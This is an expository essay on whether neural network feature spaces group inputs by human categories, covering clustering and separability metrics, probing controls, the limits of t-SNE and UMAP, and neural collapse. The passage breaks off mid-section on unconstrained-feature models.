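# Do the Feature Spaces of Neural Networks Group by Human Concepts?

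## The question, and the terms it needs

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into long lists of numbers and computes its answer from them. People who study these networks often assume that inputs of the same kind receive similar numbers, so that pictures of dogs end up closer to each other than to pictures of lorries. If this is right, the numbers inside a network reflect something like the categories of ordinary language. The assumption is older than today's networks, and it combines several claims that can be true or false separately.

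### One photograph in an image classifier

An image classifier is a neural network built to name what a picture shows. A photograph of a beagle, for example, enters the network as a grid of pixel values and passes through a stack of layers, each made up of units. In the simplest design, a unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum. The output is the unit's *activation* for that photograph.

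The activations of one layer, written in a row, form a vector. *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues, 2023) uses a 12-layer image model and records 768 activations per image at each layer. Those 768 numbers are the coordinates of a point in the layer's *feature space* (often called "latent space"). The beagle is therefore one point in the feature space of layer 3 and another in that of layer 12. A second network has its own feature spaces.

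The most familiar distance between two points is the Euclidean distance. For two activation vectors x and y, it is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their coordinates. To see how a layer arranges many images, a researcher can compute the distance between every pair. *Individual differences among deep neural network models* does this with 1,000 test images, 100 from each of ten categories, which gives a 1,000-by-1,000 table of distances for a layer. A small entry means that the layer represents the two images similarly.

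The classifier gives its answer, say "beagle", at the end of the stack. The photograph also has a *label* in the dataset, which somebody assigned and which may be wrong. A *category*, or concept, is a set of things that people put under one name. A *class* is a category as it appears in a dataset's list of labels. The standard version of ImageNet, the photograph collection that Tětková and colleagues used, has 1,000 classes. A *cluster* is a set of points that an algorithm finds from their positions alone, without using labels. A large part of the question is whether clusters and classes coincide.

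### Three kinds of training

A network starts with random weights, and training adjusts them. In *supervised training*, each example pairs an input with a label. The training algorithm repeatedly measures how far the network's answer is from the label and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The labels therefore directly influence the feature space.

*Self-supervised training* uses no labels. Instead, the network learns from a task built from the data itself, for example predicting something about a hidden part of an image from the rest. Tětková and colleagues used self-supervised training on microscope images of eight types of blood cell. They then froze the network's weights and used the cell-type labels to train only a linear classifier, called a *linear probe*, on the last layer's activations. The probe classified 85.3% of the images correctly. When they also used the labels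 to adjust the whole network, which is called *fine-tuning*, accuracy rose to 93.5%.

*Next-word prediction* is the form of self-supervised training behind current chatbots. The network receives the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to each word (strictly, each word or piece of a word) that could come next. The correct answer is the word that actually comes next in the text. A language model has activations for every word in its context, so representing a sentence as one point requires choosing which activations to use or how to average them.

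### Where the assumption comes from

The assumption is that inputs group by category in a network's feature space, with inputs from the same category lying closer together than inputs from different categories. Its first source is research on document search. In the "Automatic Classification" chapter of his textbook *Information Retrieval*, van Rijsbergen described each document by a set of keywords and scored pairs of documents by how many keywords they shared. One such score is twice the number of shared keywords divided by the sum of the two documents' keyword counts, so two documents with ten keywords each and four in common score 0.4. His *cluster hypothesis* is that "closely associated documents tend to be relevant to the same requests".

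He treated this as something to test on each collection. For a given request, the test scores all pairs in which both documents are relevant and all pairs in which only one is, then compares the two distributions over many requests. In a good collection, the pairs with two relevant documents score clearly higher. If the distributions overlap instead, grouping the documents will not help the search much.

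Machine learning took up the idea in semi-supervised learning, where few examples are labelled and many are not. The unlabelled examples are useful only if the arrangement of the inputs carries information about the classes. Chapelle, Schölkopf and Zien (2006), in *Introduction to Semi-Supervised Learning*, state this as the *cluster assumption*, that points in the same cluster probably belong to the same class. Equivalently, the boundary between two classes should run through a region with few points. In their example of handwritten digits, a very elongated zero lies halfway between a 0 and a 1, and people rarely write zeros that way. They also argue more generally that people would hardly have split a densely filled continuum into classes.

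In both versions, closeness is evidence of a shared category. Neither version implies the reverse, that all members of a category lie close together, and Chapelle and his co-editors add that a class need not form a single compact cluster. Discussions of neural networks often omit that qualification.

The other source is a theory of human thought. The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors proposed that people represent things in *conceptual spaces*, whose dimensions are qualities such as hue, pitch or temperature. *Reasoning about Categories in Conceptual Spaces* (Gärdenfors and Williams, 2001) gives a formal version in which objects are points, more similar objects are closer together, and concepts are regions. Gärdenfors's main thesis is that natural concepts occupy *convex* regions, meaning that if two points belong to a region, so does every point between them. In a flat space, if x and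 y are in the region, so is tx + (1 − t)y for every t from 0 to 1. The concept of an apple combines one region per domain, such as red in colour, round in shape and sweet in taste, with weights for how much each domain counts.

Prototypes offer an explanation of why concepts would form convex regions. If the best example of each concept is a point in the space, and every other point is assigned to the nearest of these by Euclidean distance, the resulting regions are always convex. This fits the finding that people recognise a robin as a bird faster than they recognise a penguin as one, since the robin lies nearer to the prototype. Prototypes also depend on context; Gärdenfors and Williams note that a robin is a prototypical bird while a canary is a prototypical pet bird. The convexity thesis has opponents, including Hernández Conde in *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces*.

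I would not treat these two traditions as one claim, and much of the literature's confusion starts there.

Regions around prototypes fill the whole space and touch each other, as green touches yellow, without the thinly populated gap that the cluster assumption requires. Convex regions can therefore exist without clusters, and a class made of several clusters need not be convex.

A conceptual space also differs from a feature space in having a few dimensions that people can name, and researchers often build it from human ratings of how different two things are. Bechberger and Kühnberger point out in *Grounding Psychological Shape Space in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) that a network's internal representations are hard to interpret and need not have this psychological basis. Tětková and colleagues nevertheless tested the convexity thesis in networks. *Peeking inside AI brains* (Jensen,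 2025), an article from their university, presented convexity as another similarity between machines and human brains.

### The argument in four premises

Why expect a network to share human categories at all? Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, describes a common line of thought: networks now do tasks that only people could do, people rely on concepts for these tasks, so networks must have developed the same concepts. He doubts the last step. A version about feature spaces needs four premises:

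1. A network that classifies well must place its classes where a simple read-out can tell them apart.
2. Classes so placed form groups.
3. The grouping extends to concepts that were never training labels.
4. The labels used in the tests stand for distinctions people make.

Premise 1 has some mathematical support. The final step of a typical classifier computes a score w_k · h + b_k for each class k, where h is the activation vector of the last hidden layer and w_k and b_k are trained weights. The network chooses the class with the highest score. Class k scores higher than class j wherever (w_k − w_j) · h + (b_k − b_j) is positive, which is one side of a flat boundary. The points assigned to k are those on k's side of all these boundaries, so they form a convex region. Tětková and colleagues include a proof.

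But the guarantee holds only at the last layer, and only for the classes that the network itself assigns. In earlier layers the classes may still be entangled, because later layers can separate them. High accuracy also doesn't show what distinction the network has learned. Freiesleben cites a classifier that may distinguish huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. He also notes that networks can fit random noise perfectly, so a clean separation of the training examples doesn't prove that the members of a class have anything in common.

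The step from separation to groups (premise 2) can fail even in two dimensions. Suppose class A has points at (0, 1) and (100, 1), and class B has points at (0, −1) and (100, −1). The horizontal axis separates the classes perfectly, but each point is 2 units from a member of the other class and 100 units from its own partner. Any sensible clustering algorithm would therefore pair an A with a B on the left and another A with a B on the right. Real networks have hundreds of dimensions, which makes separation easier still but tends to make distances between points more alike and so less informative. However, Cohen, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*, draw on theory that links the geometry of an object's set of activation vectors to how well a layer supports classification, so separation and grouping may well go together in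 practice.

Premise 3 needs more support, since nothing in supervised training directly rewards a network for grouping what its labels ignore. A pedestrian detector has no output for "head" or "leg". It may need to detect them to reach its answer, or it may use something else, such as textures that predict the label and have no name in any language. The training task also does not fully determine a network's features. In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, networks that differed only in their random starting weights reached almost the same accuracy (84.4 to 85.9% for one architecture) but differed in their deeper layers. Premise 1 doesn't apply to self-supervised training, which has no labels, so any grouping there has to come from regularities in the data and from the training task.

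The labels themselves may also be a problem. Van Rijsbergen, following an earlier author, argues that every classification serves some purpose, and the purpose of a dataset's list of classes may be a competition or a product. Datasets also usually allow one correct label per image, whereas people choose among several. *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity* gives the example of an image that most people would call a house, although "a stack of bricks" is technically correct. If premise 4 fails, a low score may be due to the labels, and a high score may show agreement with a list that nobody uses outside the dataset. Some tests use human labels only indirectly. Tětková and colleagues trained the classifier on the dataset's labels but measured convexity for the groups of inputs that the model assigned to each class. This tests the model's decisions and leaves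 open whether people would group the inputs the same way.

The answer matters to anyone who interprets a network's activations. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022) reviews methods that tie words such as "eye" to vectors in a layer, partly so that engineers can check a safety-critical network against what they know about the world. One of these methods clusters the activation vectors of image patches and treats each cluster as a concept. If a cluster follows the lighting or the background, an engineer who names it "wheel" is checking something the network does not compute.

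## What it can mean for activations to group by concept

The four points in the plane showed that a flat boundary can separate two classes that form no groups. Separation and clustering are only two of the things people mean when they report that a network groups its inputs by concept. At least five claims go under that description:

- Members of a class lie closer to each other than to members of other classes.
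- An algorithm that has no access to the labels finds clusters that match the classes.
- A point's nearest neighbours carry the same label as the point.
- A flat boundary separates the classes.
- Similar categories lie nearer to each other than dissimilar ones, cats nearer to dogs than to cars.

Each claim has its own scores, and a layer can score well on one claim and badly on another. In an artificial example, a layer has only two units, so its feature space is a plane. The activations for 100 cat photographs are evenly spaced along a horizontal line of length 20, at height 1. Those for 100 dog photographs are spaced the same way along a parallel line of the same length, at height −1. The lines are 2 apart, and adjacent points on each line are about 0.2 apart. Horizontal position could represent something that varies in both classes, such as brightness.

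### Compact classes

The simplest score is the *distance ratio*, the mean distance between points of different classes divided by the mean distance between points of the same class. A value of 1 means that points of the same class are, on average, as far apart as points of different classes.

Two points picked at random on a line of length L are L/3 apart on average, which gives 20/3 = 6.67 within a class. A cat and a dog whose horizontal positions differ by t are √(t² + 4) apart. Small values of t are more common than large ones, with density 2(20 − t)/400, so the mean distance between the classes is

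(1/200) × ∫ (20 − t) √(t² + 4) dt, from t = 0 to t = 20.

The part of the integral with the factor 20 comes to 4,139.9 and the part with the factor t to 2,704.1. Their difference, divided by 200, is 7.18. The distance ratio is therefore 7.18/6.67, or 1.08. (This treats the lines as continuous. With exactly 100 evenly spaced points on each, the figures are 7.24 and 6.80, and the ratio is 1.06.)

So on average, a cat is barely closer to other cats than to dogs, even though no dog lies on the cats' line. The ratio averages over the whole class, and most members of a long class are far apart. The ratio can also be misleadingly high. If two of three classes are completely mixed and the third is far away, the distances to the third class raise the ratio.

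The *silhouette score* avoids this second problem. For each point i, a(i) is the mean distance to the other points of its class, and b(i) is the mean distance to the points of the nearest other class. The point's score is

s(i) = (b(i) − a(i)) / max(a(i), b(i)),

and the layer's score is the average over all points. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, use this form, which runs from −1 to 1, with values around 0 for classes that barely separate. A cat at the end of its line scores about 0.03 and one in the middle about 0.1. The average is roughly 0.07, so by this score too the layer hardly groups cats and dogs. Both measures favour round classes. A low value does not distinguish a class that overlaps another from one that is merely long, or that comes in several pieces.

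### Clusters found without labels

The second claim requires a clustering algorithm. The most common one, *k-means*, places k centres, assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats the last two steps. The goal is to minimise the sum of squared distances between points and their assigned centres. Because the result depends on where the centres start, people usually run it several times and keep the run with the smallest sum.

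With k = 2 there are two obvious ways to divide the lines. Splitting them by class puts a centre in the middle of each line, and the mean squared distance to the centre is 20²/12 = 33.3. Cutting both lines in half puts the centres at (5, 0) and (15, 0) if the lines start at zero, and the mean squared distance is 10²/12 + 1 = 9.3. A run that starts with the split by class will stay there, but repeating the algorithm from different starts and keeping the lowest sum would select the second division. Each of its two clusters contains 50 cats and 50 dogs.

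The *adjusted Rand index* (ARI) scores the match by counting pairs of points. Among 200 points there are 19,900 pairs. Of these, 9,900 share a class and 9,900 share a cluster. The pairs that share both come from four sets of 50 points, which makes 4 × 1,225 = 4,900. If clusters and classes had nothing to do with each other, the expected number would be 9,900 × 9,900/19,900 = 4,925. The index is the surplus over that expectation, divided by the largest surplus possible:

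ARI = (4,900 − 4,925) / (9,900 − 4,925) = −0.005.

When the classes and clusters differ in size, the average of the two pair counts replaces the 9,900 in the denominator. Subtracting the expected value matters because the plain Rand index, the share of pairs on which clusters and labels agree, would be 0.50 and look like half a success.

Two other scores are common. *Normalised mutual information* (NMI) is 2I/(H₁ + H₂), where H₁ and H₂ are the entropies of the clusters and the classes (how uncertain a random point's cluster or class is) and I is how much knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other. *Purity* gives each cluster its most frequent label and reports the share of points that carry it. On the two lines, these scores depend heavily on the clustering:

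| Clustering of the 200 points | ARI | NMI | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means, 2 clusters | −0.005 | 0 | 0.50 |
| k-means, 20 clusters | 0.09 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Linking all points less than 1 unit apart | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With 20 clusters, k-means cuts each line into ten short pieces, none of which mixes cats and dogs. Purity is then perfect, but splitting a cluster can never lower purity, so the score means little without the number of clusters. The algorithm in the last row joins points in chains and recovers both classes exactly. All three rows use the same points, so ARI depends on the algorithm and its settings as well as the layer. A low ARI is therefore weak evidence that the layer has no groups.

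*HOLE* (Athreya and Rosen, 2025) avoids choosing a single linking distance by trying them all. At each layer, it joins points at most ε apart and records how the connected groups merge as ε grows. The two lines would give 200 separate points until ε reaches about 0.2, two groups that match the classes until ε reaches 2, and a single group after that. The wide range of ε that gives two groups is the evidence for two clusters. However, one row of stray points across the gap could join the classes.

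Density-based methods look for crowded regions instead. Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, estimate the density around each image from the distances to its k nearest neighbours. A point is a *density peak* if it is denser than all its neighbours and is not in the neighbourhood of a denser point. Every other point joins the peak of its nearest denser neighbour. The algorithm then finds the saddle between two adjoining peaks, which is the densest point on their border, and merges the peaks if the difference in log density between peak and saddle is small enough that it could be chance. The threshold is 2Z√((4k + 2)/(k(k + 1))), where Z sets the confidence required. For k = 30 and Z = 1 it is 0.72, so a separate peak has to be about twice as dense as the saddle. The method does not require the number of clusters in advance or assume that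 they are round.

### Labels as a standard for clusters

ARI, NMI and purity all score a clustering by how well it matches the labels, which assumes the labels are the right answer. Jeon, Kuo and colleagues (2023) dispute this practice in *Classes are not Clusters*. They argue that labels can come from a source unrelated to the measured features, so nobody knows beforehand whether the classes form clusters. One class may consist of several clusters, as Chapelle and his co-editors already allowed, and several classes may share one cluster or lie side by side without a gap.

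Their example is Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small images of clothing in ten classes. For every pair of classes, they computed a score based on how many points lie nearer to the other class's centre than to their own, where 1 means that none do. Trousers and sneakers scored 1.00. Pullovers and coats scored 0.45, coats and shirts 0.41, and pullovers and shirts 0.37. Pullovers, coats and shirts overlap in the pixel data, so an algorithm that put them into one cluster would describe the data accurately but score worse when judged against the class labels.

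Other datasets show the same mismatch. *A Critical Note on the Evaluation of Clustering Algorithms* (2019) describes a dataset whose "abnormal" class falls into two dense regions, and concludes that the dataset's labels cannot be used to score a clustering fairly. In an example from *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025), six labelled classes may form only three clusters, because three of the classes merge into one cluster and two others merge into another.

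These cases mostly involve raw or lightly processed data, and a trained network might well separate such classes. But a test of whether it does can't assume that it does. *Classes are not Clusters* recommends comparing classes pair by pair, which at least shows where a poor overall score comes from. The labels also cause difficulties. Broad classes tend to split more than narrow ones, and according to *KG-Neighbor* (2026), a point whose neighbours mostly carry another label may have either a wrong label or two valid ones.

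### Neighbours and flat boundaries

*Neighbour agreement* does without clusters. For each of N points, take the k nearest other points, find the share that has the same label, and average:

(1/N) Σᵢ (number of i's k nearest neighbours with i's label) / k.

Doimo and colleagues set k to a tenth of the number of images per class, which gives k = 10 for the cats and dogs. The ten nearest neighbours of every point are on its own line, except for the four points at the ends. For those, the tenth neighbour along the line is 2.02 units away, but the nearest point on the other line is only 2 units away. The agreement is 0.998, and it is exactly 1 for any k up to 9. With shuffled labels it would be about 0.5.

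Neighbour agreement measures only whether nearby inputs share a category, so a class scattered over fifty distant clumps would still score 1 if each clump held enough points. A high score is therefore not evidence that the whole category lies in one place.

A linear probe tests for *linear separability*. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) popularized a version that turns a layer's activation vector h into class probabilities by computing softmax(Wh + b), where W and b are the probe's own weights and softmax converts scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. For the two lines, the probe needs only the height, because everything above zero is a cat. It makes no errors, yet height accounts for only 3% of the total variance in the layer, and position along the lines accounts for the other 97%. A perfect probe shows that some direction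 separates the categories, but that direction may contribute almost nothing to the distances between points.

Perfect nearest-neighbour accuracy doesn't imply that a linear probe will work well either. Suppose the activations for cat images form two tight clumps at opposite corners of a square, and those for dog images form clumps at the other two corners. Each image's nearest neighbours share its label, but no straight line can put more than three of the four clumps on the correct side.

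A probe also needs to be tested on images it wasn't trained on. With 768 activations per image, a flat boundary can split any 769 images into any two groups, barring exact coincidences such as duplicates. A probe can therefore reach perfect accuracy on its training images even when the labels are meaningless. Alain and Bengio warn of this and, for layers with millions of activations, train the probe on a random subset of the activations.

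### Relations between categories

The remaining claim is about how whole categories are arranged. The usual test compares a table of the distances between each pair of classes in the feature space with a table of how similar people find the categories, or how far apart they are in a taxonomy. Neuroscientists introduced this approach as *representational similarity analysis*, and it also works with individual inputs instead of classes. A common score is the rank correlation, 1 − 6Σd²/(m(m² − 1)), where m is the number of pairs and d is the difference between a pair's ranks in the two tables. The score is 1 when the pairs have the same order in both tables.

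Suppose that photographs of cars occupy a third line, 4 units below the dogs. The mean distance is then 7.18 between cats and dogs, 8.21 between dogs and cars, and 9.52 between cats and cars. This is the order people would expect, so the rank correlation is 1, even though none of the three classes is compact. But with only three pairs, a random arrangement would produce this order one time in six. Ten classes would give 45 pairs and a much stronger test.

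Relational order can hold among classes that overlap almost completely, as long as their averages are in the right places. Conversely, a network might put every class in a tight ball at the same distance from all the others. It would pass the other four tests but contain no information about which categories are alike.

### What many dimensions do to distance

When activations have hundreds of dimensions, the distances between them can be nearly equal. If points have D independent coordinates, each with variance 1, the squared distance between two points averages 2D, so a typical distance is about √(2D). The standard deviation of the distance stays near 1 however large D is. With 768 dimensions, almost all distances are within a few units of 39.2.

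If two classes differ by 5 units along a single coordinate, the typical distance between members of different classes becomes √(1,536 + 25) = 39.5, which gives a distance ratio of 1.008. The distances barely reflect the category, yet a boundary halfway between the class means puts 99.4% of the points on the correct side.

This makes scores hard to compare between layers. Jeon and his co-authors model added dimensions as a constant added to every distance, and show that this shift changes the silhouette score. If a point is on average 5 units from its own class and 10 from the nearest other class, its silhouette is 0.5. Adding 20 units to both distances lowers the silhouette to 0.17, although they still differ by 5 units. A silhouette that rises from one layer to another may therefore reflect a change in dimension more than a change in grouping.

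High dimensionality also distorts nearest neighbours. A few points near the centre of the data become *hubs*, which appear among the nearest neighbours of a large share of all other points. In one layer of a 152-layer image classifier, Doimo and colleagues found a single image in the neighbourhoods of 75,663 out of 90,000 images. The hubs were mostly simple pictures, such as dots or blobs on a plain background. The severity of the problem differs from layer to layer because it depends on the number of directions in which the data actually vary, which is often far below the number of units.

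### Controls

Each of these scores means little without comparison to the score the same procedure gives when the supposed cause of the grouping is absent.

The easiest control is to shuffle the labels among the points and repeat the whole analysis. This shows what score the method can get from chance and its own flexibility alone. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), which tests language models for geographical knowledge, repeats the shuffle ten times and averages the error. It then reports 1 − (error with real labels)/(error with shuffled labels), where 0 means no improvement over shuffled labels and 1 means no errors.

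To test whether training produced the grouping, which shuffling can't do, researchers run the same inputs through a copy of the network with random weights. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that using an untrained network's layers instead of the input reduced the probes' error from 8% to 2%. Without this comparison, a 2% error in a trained network might be wrongly credited to training.

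The 8% is a third control because it comes from raw pixels. Images of the same digit already resemble each other, so a flat boundary can separate most of them from other digits. ImageNet is much harder. The probe was wrong for 99% of its images when applied to raw pixels, against 31% at the last block of a trained network, so the input alone explains very little of the probe's success there. For text, the equivalent of raw pixels is a list of word counts. Two reports on football matches share words such as "goal" and "league", so they lie close together before any network has processed them. To show that a language model contributes to grouping articles by topic, its activations have to group them better than word counts do.

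A probe is trained, so some of its accuracy may come from what it learns in training rather than from how the activations are organised. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked how much. Their real task was to predict each word's part of speech, one of 45 tags, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the *control task*, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag. If "run" draws tag 17, it has tag 17 in every sentence. Grammar doesn't help with this task, so the probe must recognise each word and memorise its tag. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

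A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored about the same on the real task (97.3%) but reached 92.8% on the control, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second was more selective (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself.

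*Probing via Prompting* (2022) criticizes this method. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on a control task of this kind and would count as the least selective of the probes compared, but the paper's other experiments pointed the opposite way. Its explanation is that the activations may contain the information needed for the control task even though the labels are random. The objection is fair, since ELMo's activations do contain the identity of the word. Selectivity then measures how much easier the real task is than a lookup table, which is useful but does not prove that the activations encode the property. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) nevertheless treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations "genuinely" encode the property.

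A control works best when it targets a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to success when patched back in. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore gives all activations at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels within each position, and all 50 main probes outperform it.

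The same idea would suit broad categories in image networks. Suppose a probe separates ImageNet's animals from its artefacts. A researcher could assign each of the 1,000 classes at random to one of two invented groups and train the same kind of probe to separate those groups. If the new probe does nearly as well, the original result shows only that the layer keeps the 1,000 classes apart, not that it groups the animals together.

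### Why t-SNE and UMAP plots are weak evidence

Many papers support a claim about grouping with a picture in which each input is a dot, coloured by class, and the colours form neat islands. The usual tools are t-SNE and UMAP, two algorithms that draw high-dimensional data in two dimensions. t-SNE first converts the distances d from a point i into neighbour weights,

p(j|i) = exp(−d(i,j)²/2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−d(i,k)²/2σᵢ²).

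The width σᵢ depends on a setting called *perplexity*, roughly the number of neighbours that count for each point. The algorithm then moves the dots in the plane until a similar set of weights, computed from their positions, matches the original weights as closely as it can.

*Clustering with t-SNE, provably* (Linderman and Steinerberger, 2017) gives good support for such plots by proving that t-SNE recovers clusters that are well separated in the data. But someone reading a plot has to reason in the other direction, from separate groups of points in the picture to clusters in the data, and a result by Bergam and colleagues weakens that inference.

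Adding the same constant C to every squared distance doesn't change the t-SNE plot. Each term in the formula's numerator and denominator gains the factor exp(−C/2σᵢ²), which cancels, so the weights stay the same. For example, if squared distances are 1 within classes and 9 between them, the ratio of the distances is 3. Adding 1,000 makes the squared distances 1,001 and 1,009 and lowers the ratio to 1.004, but t-SNE draws the same plot. Bergam and colleagues prove that a plot with a perfect silhouette score of 1 can come from data with any silhouette score between 0 and 1. They also took 200 points with nearly equal distances, changed the squared distances by about 1%, and got very different plots.

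Plots can also hide clusters. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two groups in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed both groups. When they added one point at the overall mean, the plot no longer showed them. In so many dimensions, the mean is closer to most points than they are to each other (about 45 units against 63, if each coordinate has variance 1), so the new point became the nearest neighbour of nearly every other point. A single added point affected UMAP less, but several could still change its clusters. Like t-SNE, UMAP also drew similar clusters for strongly and weakly clustered data. These cases were constructed, and ordinary activations may be less prone to such distortions, but nobody can tell from the plot alone whether they have occurred.

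The settings matter on ordinary data too. In *Classes are not Clusters*, Jeon and colleagues ran t-SNE on 94 labelled datasets with perplexities from 1 to 1,024. Intermediate values, which people commonly choose, exaggerated the separation between classes. The plots showed overlap more reliably. For example, pullovers, coats and shirts overlapped in the Fashion-MNIST data and in every plot. If two classes mix in a t-SNE plot, they probably mix in the data, but a wide gap between them is much weaker evidence that they are separate in the data.

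Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, reviewed 136 papers that use such projections, 75 of them with t-SNE and 31 with UMAP. They consider both tools suitable for finding neighbours, clusters and outliers, but unsuitable for judging how far apart classes or clusters are or how dense a cluster is. Bergam and colleagues would disagree about outliers, because t-SNE blended fraudulent accounts into the ordinary ones in their test on financial data. The two groups agree about class separation, which is what a plot coloured by class is usually meant to show. *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP* recommends principal component analysis (PCA) for that purpose, which projects the data onto the directions of greatest variance and preserves large distances more faithfully. But PCA can also hide the separation between classes. For the cats and dogs, the first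 principal component is the position along the lines, so the two classes would overlap in a plot of that component alone.

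## Classes the network was trained to tell apart

Grouping by category should be easiest to find in a supervised classifier's training images, since training pushed the network to tell their classes apart. If separation and grouping (premises 1 and 2) fail there, there is little reason to expect them to hold for categories the network never had to distinguish.

A typical classifier's last layer draws only flat boundaries between classes. If the network reaches 100% training accuracy, the training classes must therefore be linearly separable in the last hidden layer, whatever the classes are.

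Classifying images correctly does not guarantee that each class forms a compact group. ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier with 18 layers, has 512 activations in its last hidden layer. With ten classes, the differences between the classes' weight vectors span at most nine directions. Two images could differ by any amount in the other 503 directions and still receive the same class probabilities. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) point out more generally in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* that networks with identical decision boundaries need not have tight groups.

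Any pressure towards compactness must come from how people train these networks. The usual loss, *cross-entropy*, is −log p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. If there are two classes and the correct one scores 2 higher than the other, the loss is 0.127, and if it scores 10 higher, the loss is 0.00005. The network's answer is right in both cases, but the training algorithm can still lower the loss by widening the gap. Researchers often continue training long after the network classifies every training example correctly.

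### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, measured what happens to the last-layer activations in this late period. They found four regularities, which they call *neural collapse*:

- The activations of all training images in a class converge on the class mean.
- The class means spread out evenly. Measured from the overall mean, they approach equal lengths and equal angles, and the angles are as wide as equal angles can be.
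- Each class's weight vector w_k comes to point in the same direction as its class mean.
- The network's decision comes to match a simple rule, which is to choose the class with the nearest mean.

Papyan and his co-authors prove that, for a last layer with the best possible weights, the first two properties imply the other two. The step to the nearest-mean rule is short. Write h for an image's activation vector, m for the overall mean and μ_k for the mean of class k. Then

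‖h − μ_k‖² = ‖h − m‖² − 2(h − m) · (μ_k − m) + ‖μ_k − m‖².

The first term on the right is the same for every class, and so is the last when the class means have equal lengths. The class with the largest product in the middle term, which is the class with the highest score, then also has the nearest mean. A fully collapsed classifier therefore works the way the prototype account of concepts describes, with each class mean as the prototype.

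The experiments covered three families of image classifier (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) and seven datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, ImageNet, the house numbers of SVHN, and the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10. All classes within a dataset had the same number of training images. Each of the 21 combinations of classifier and dataset was trained with 10 or 25 learning rates, making 480 models in total, and the paper reports the model with the best final test error for each combination. The measures of collapse fell during training and kept falling after the training error had effectively reached zero. Collapse is a matter of degree, as *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) points out, and it begins before the training error reaches zero.

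For the first property, the paper's measure is

NC1 = trace(Σ_W Σ_B†) / C.

Here C is the number of classes, Σ_W is the covariance of the activations around their own class means, and Σ_B is the covariance of the class means around the overall mean. The symbol † marks a pseudoinverse, which inverts Σ_B only in the directions in which the class means differ. A value near 0 means the spread within classes is negligible compared with the spread between them.

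NC1 ignores spread in directions where the class means don't differ. For the cats and dogs on their two parallel lines, it is exactly 0, because the class means differ only in height and no class varies in height. The pseudoinverse drops the direction along the lines, where each class is 20 units long. Hui and her colleagues use a stricter ratio, the mean squared distance of points from their class mean divided by the mean squared distance of the class means from the overall mean. On the two lines, it is 33.3/1 = 33.3. Classes could in principle be long and thin even when NC1 is low, but Hui and her colleagues found that their own ratio also approached zero on the training images in many settings. On CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10, however, some spread remained even after the training loss had fallen below 0.00001.

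The even arrangement of the class means is called a *simplex equiangular tight frame*. Its angle follows from two facts. Scaled to length 1, the C centred means add up to zero, and every pair has the same cosine c. The squared length of their sum is C + C(C − 1)c, which must be 0, so

c = −1/(C − 1).

With three classes the cosine is −1/2, so the means are 120 degrees apart. They could lie at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides 1.73 long. With four classes the means form a regular tetrahedron. With ten classes the angle is 96.4 degrees, and with ImageNet's 1,000 it is 90.06, so the means of a large classifier would be almost at right angles to each other.

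Premise 2 is therefore well supported for training images. Once the classes have shrunk towards separate, evenly spaced points, the distance ratio is very high, nearly every neighbour of an image shares its label, and k-means with the right number of clusters can recover the classes.

Papyan and his co-authors also link collapse to better performance on new images. Test accuracy rose between the first epoch without training errors and the last epoch in 18 of their 21 combinations, and the median change across all 21 was a gain of 0.35 percentage points. However, accuracy fell for two of the three ImageNet networks, from 65.0% to 62.4% in one case. Collapse and the gains in accuracy happen in the same phase of training, but this is weak evidence that collapse causes the gains.

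### Collapse from the labels alone

The loss does not require the classes to shrink. The most common explanation for why they do uses a drastic simplification that *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (2020) named. A large network can produce almost any set of last-layer activations for its training images, so theorists remove the earlier layers and treat each training image's activation vector as a free variable, chosen together with the last layer's weights.

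In *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021) minimise the average cross-entropy plus a penalty on the squared size of the activations, weights and biases. The penalty stands in for *weight decay*, the common practice of penalising large weights during training.

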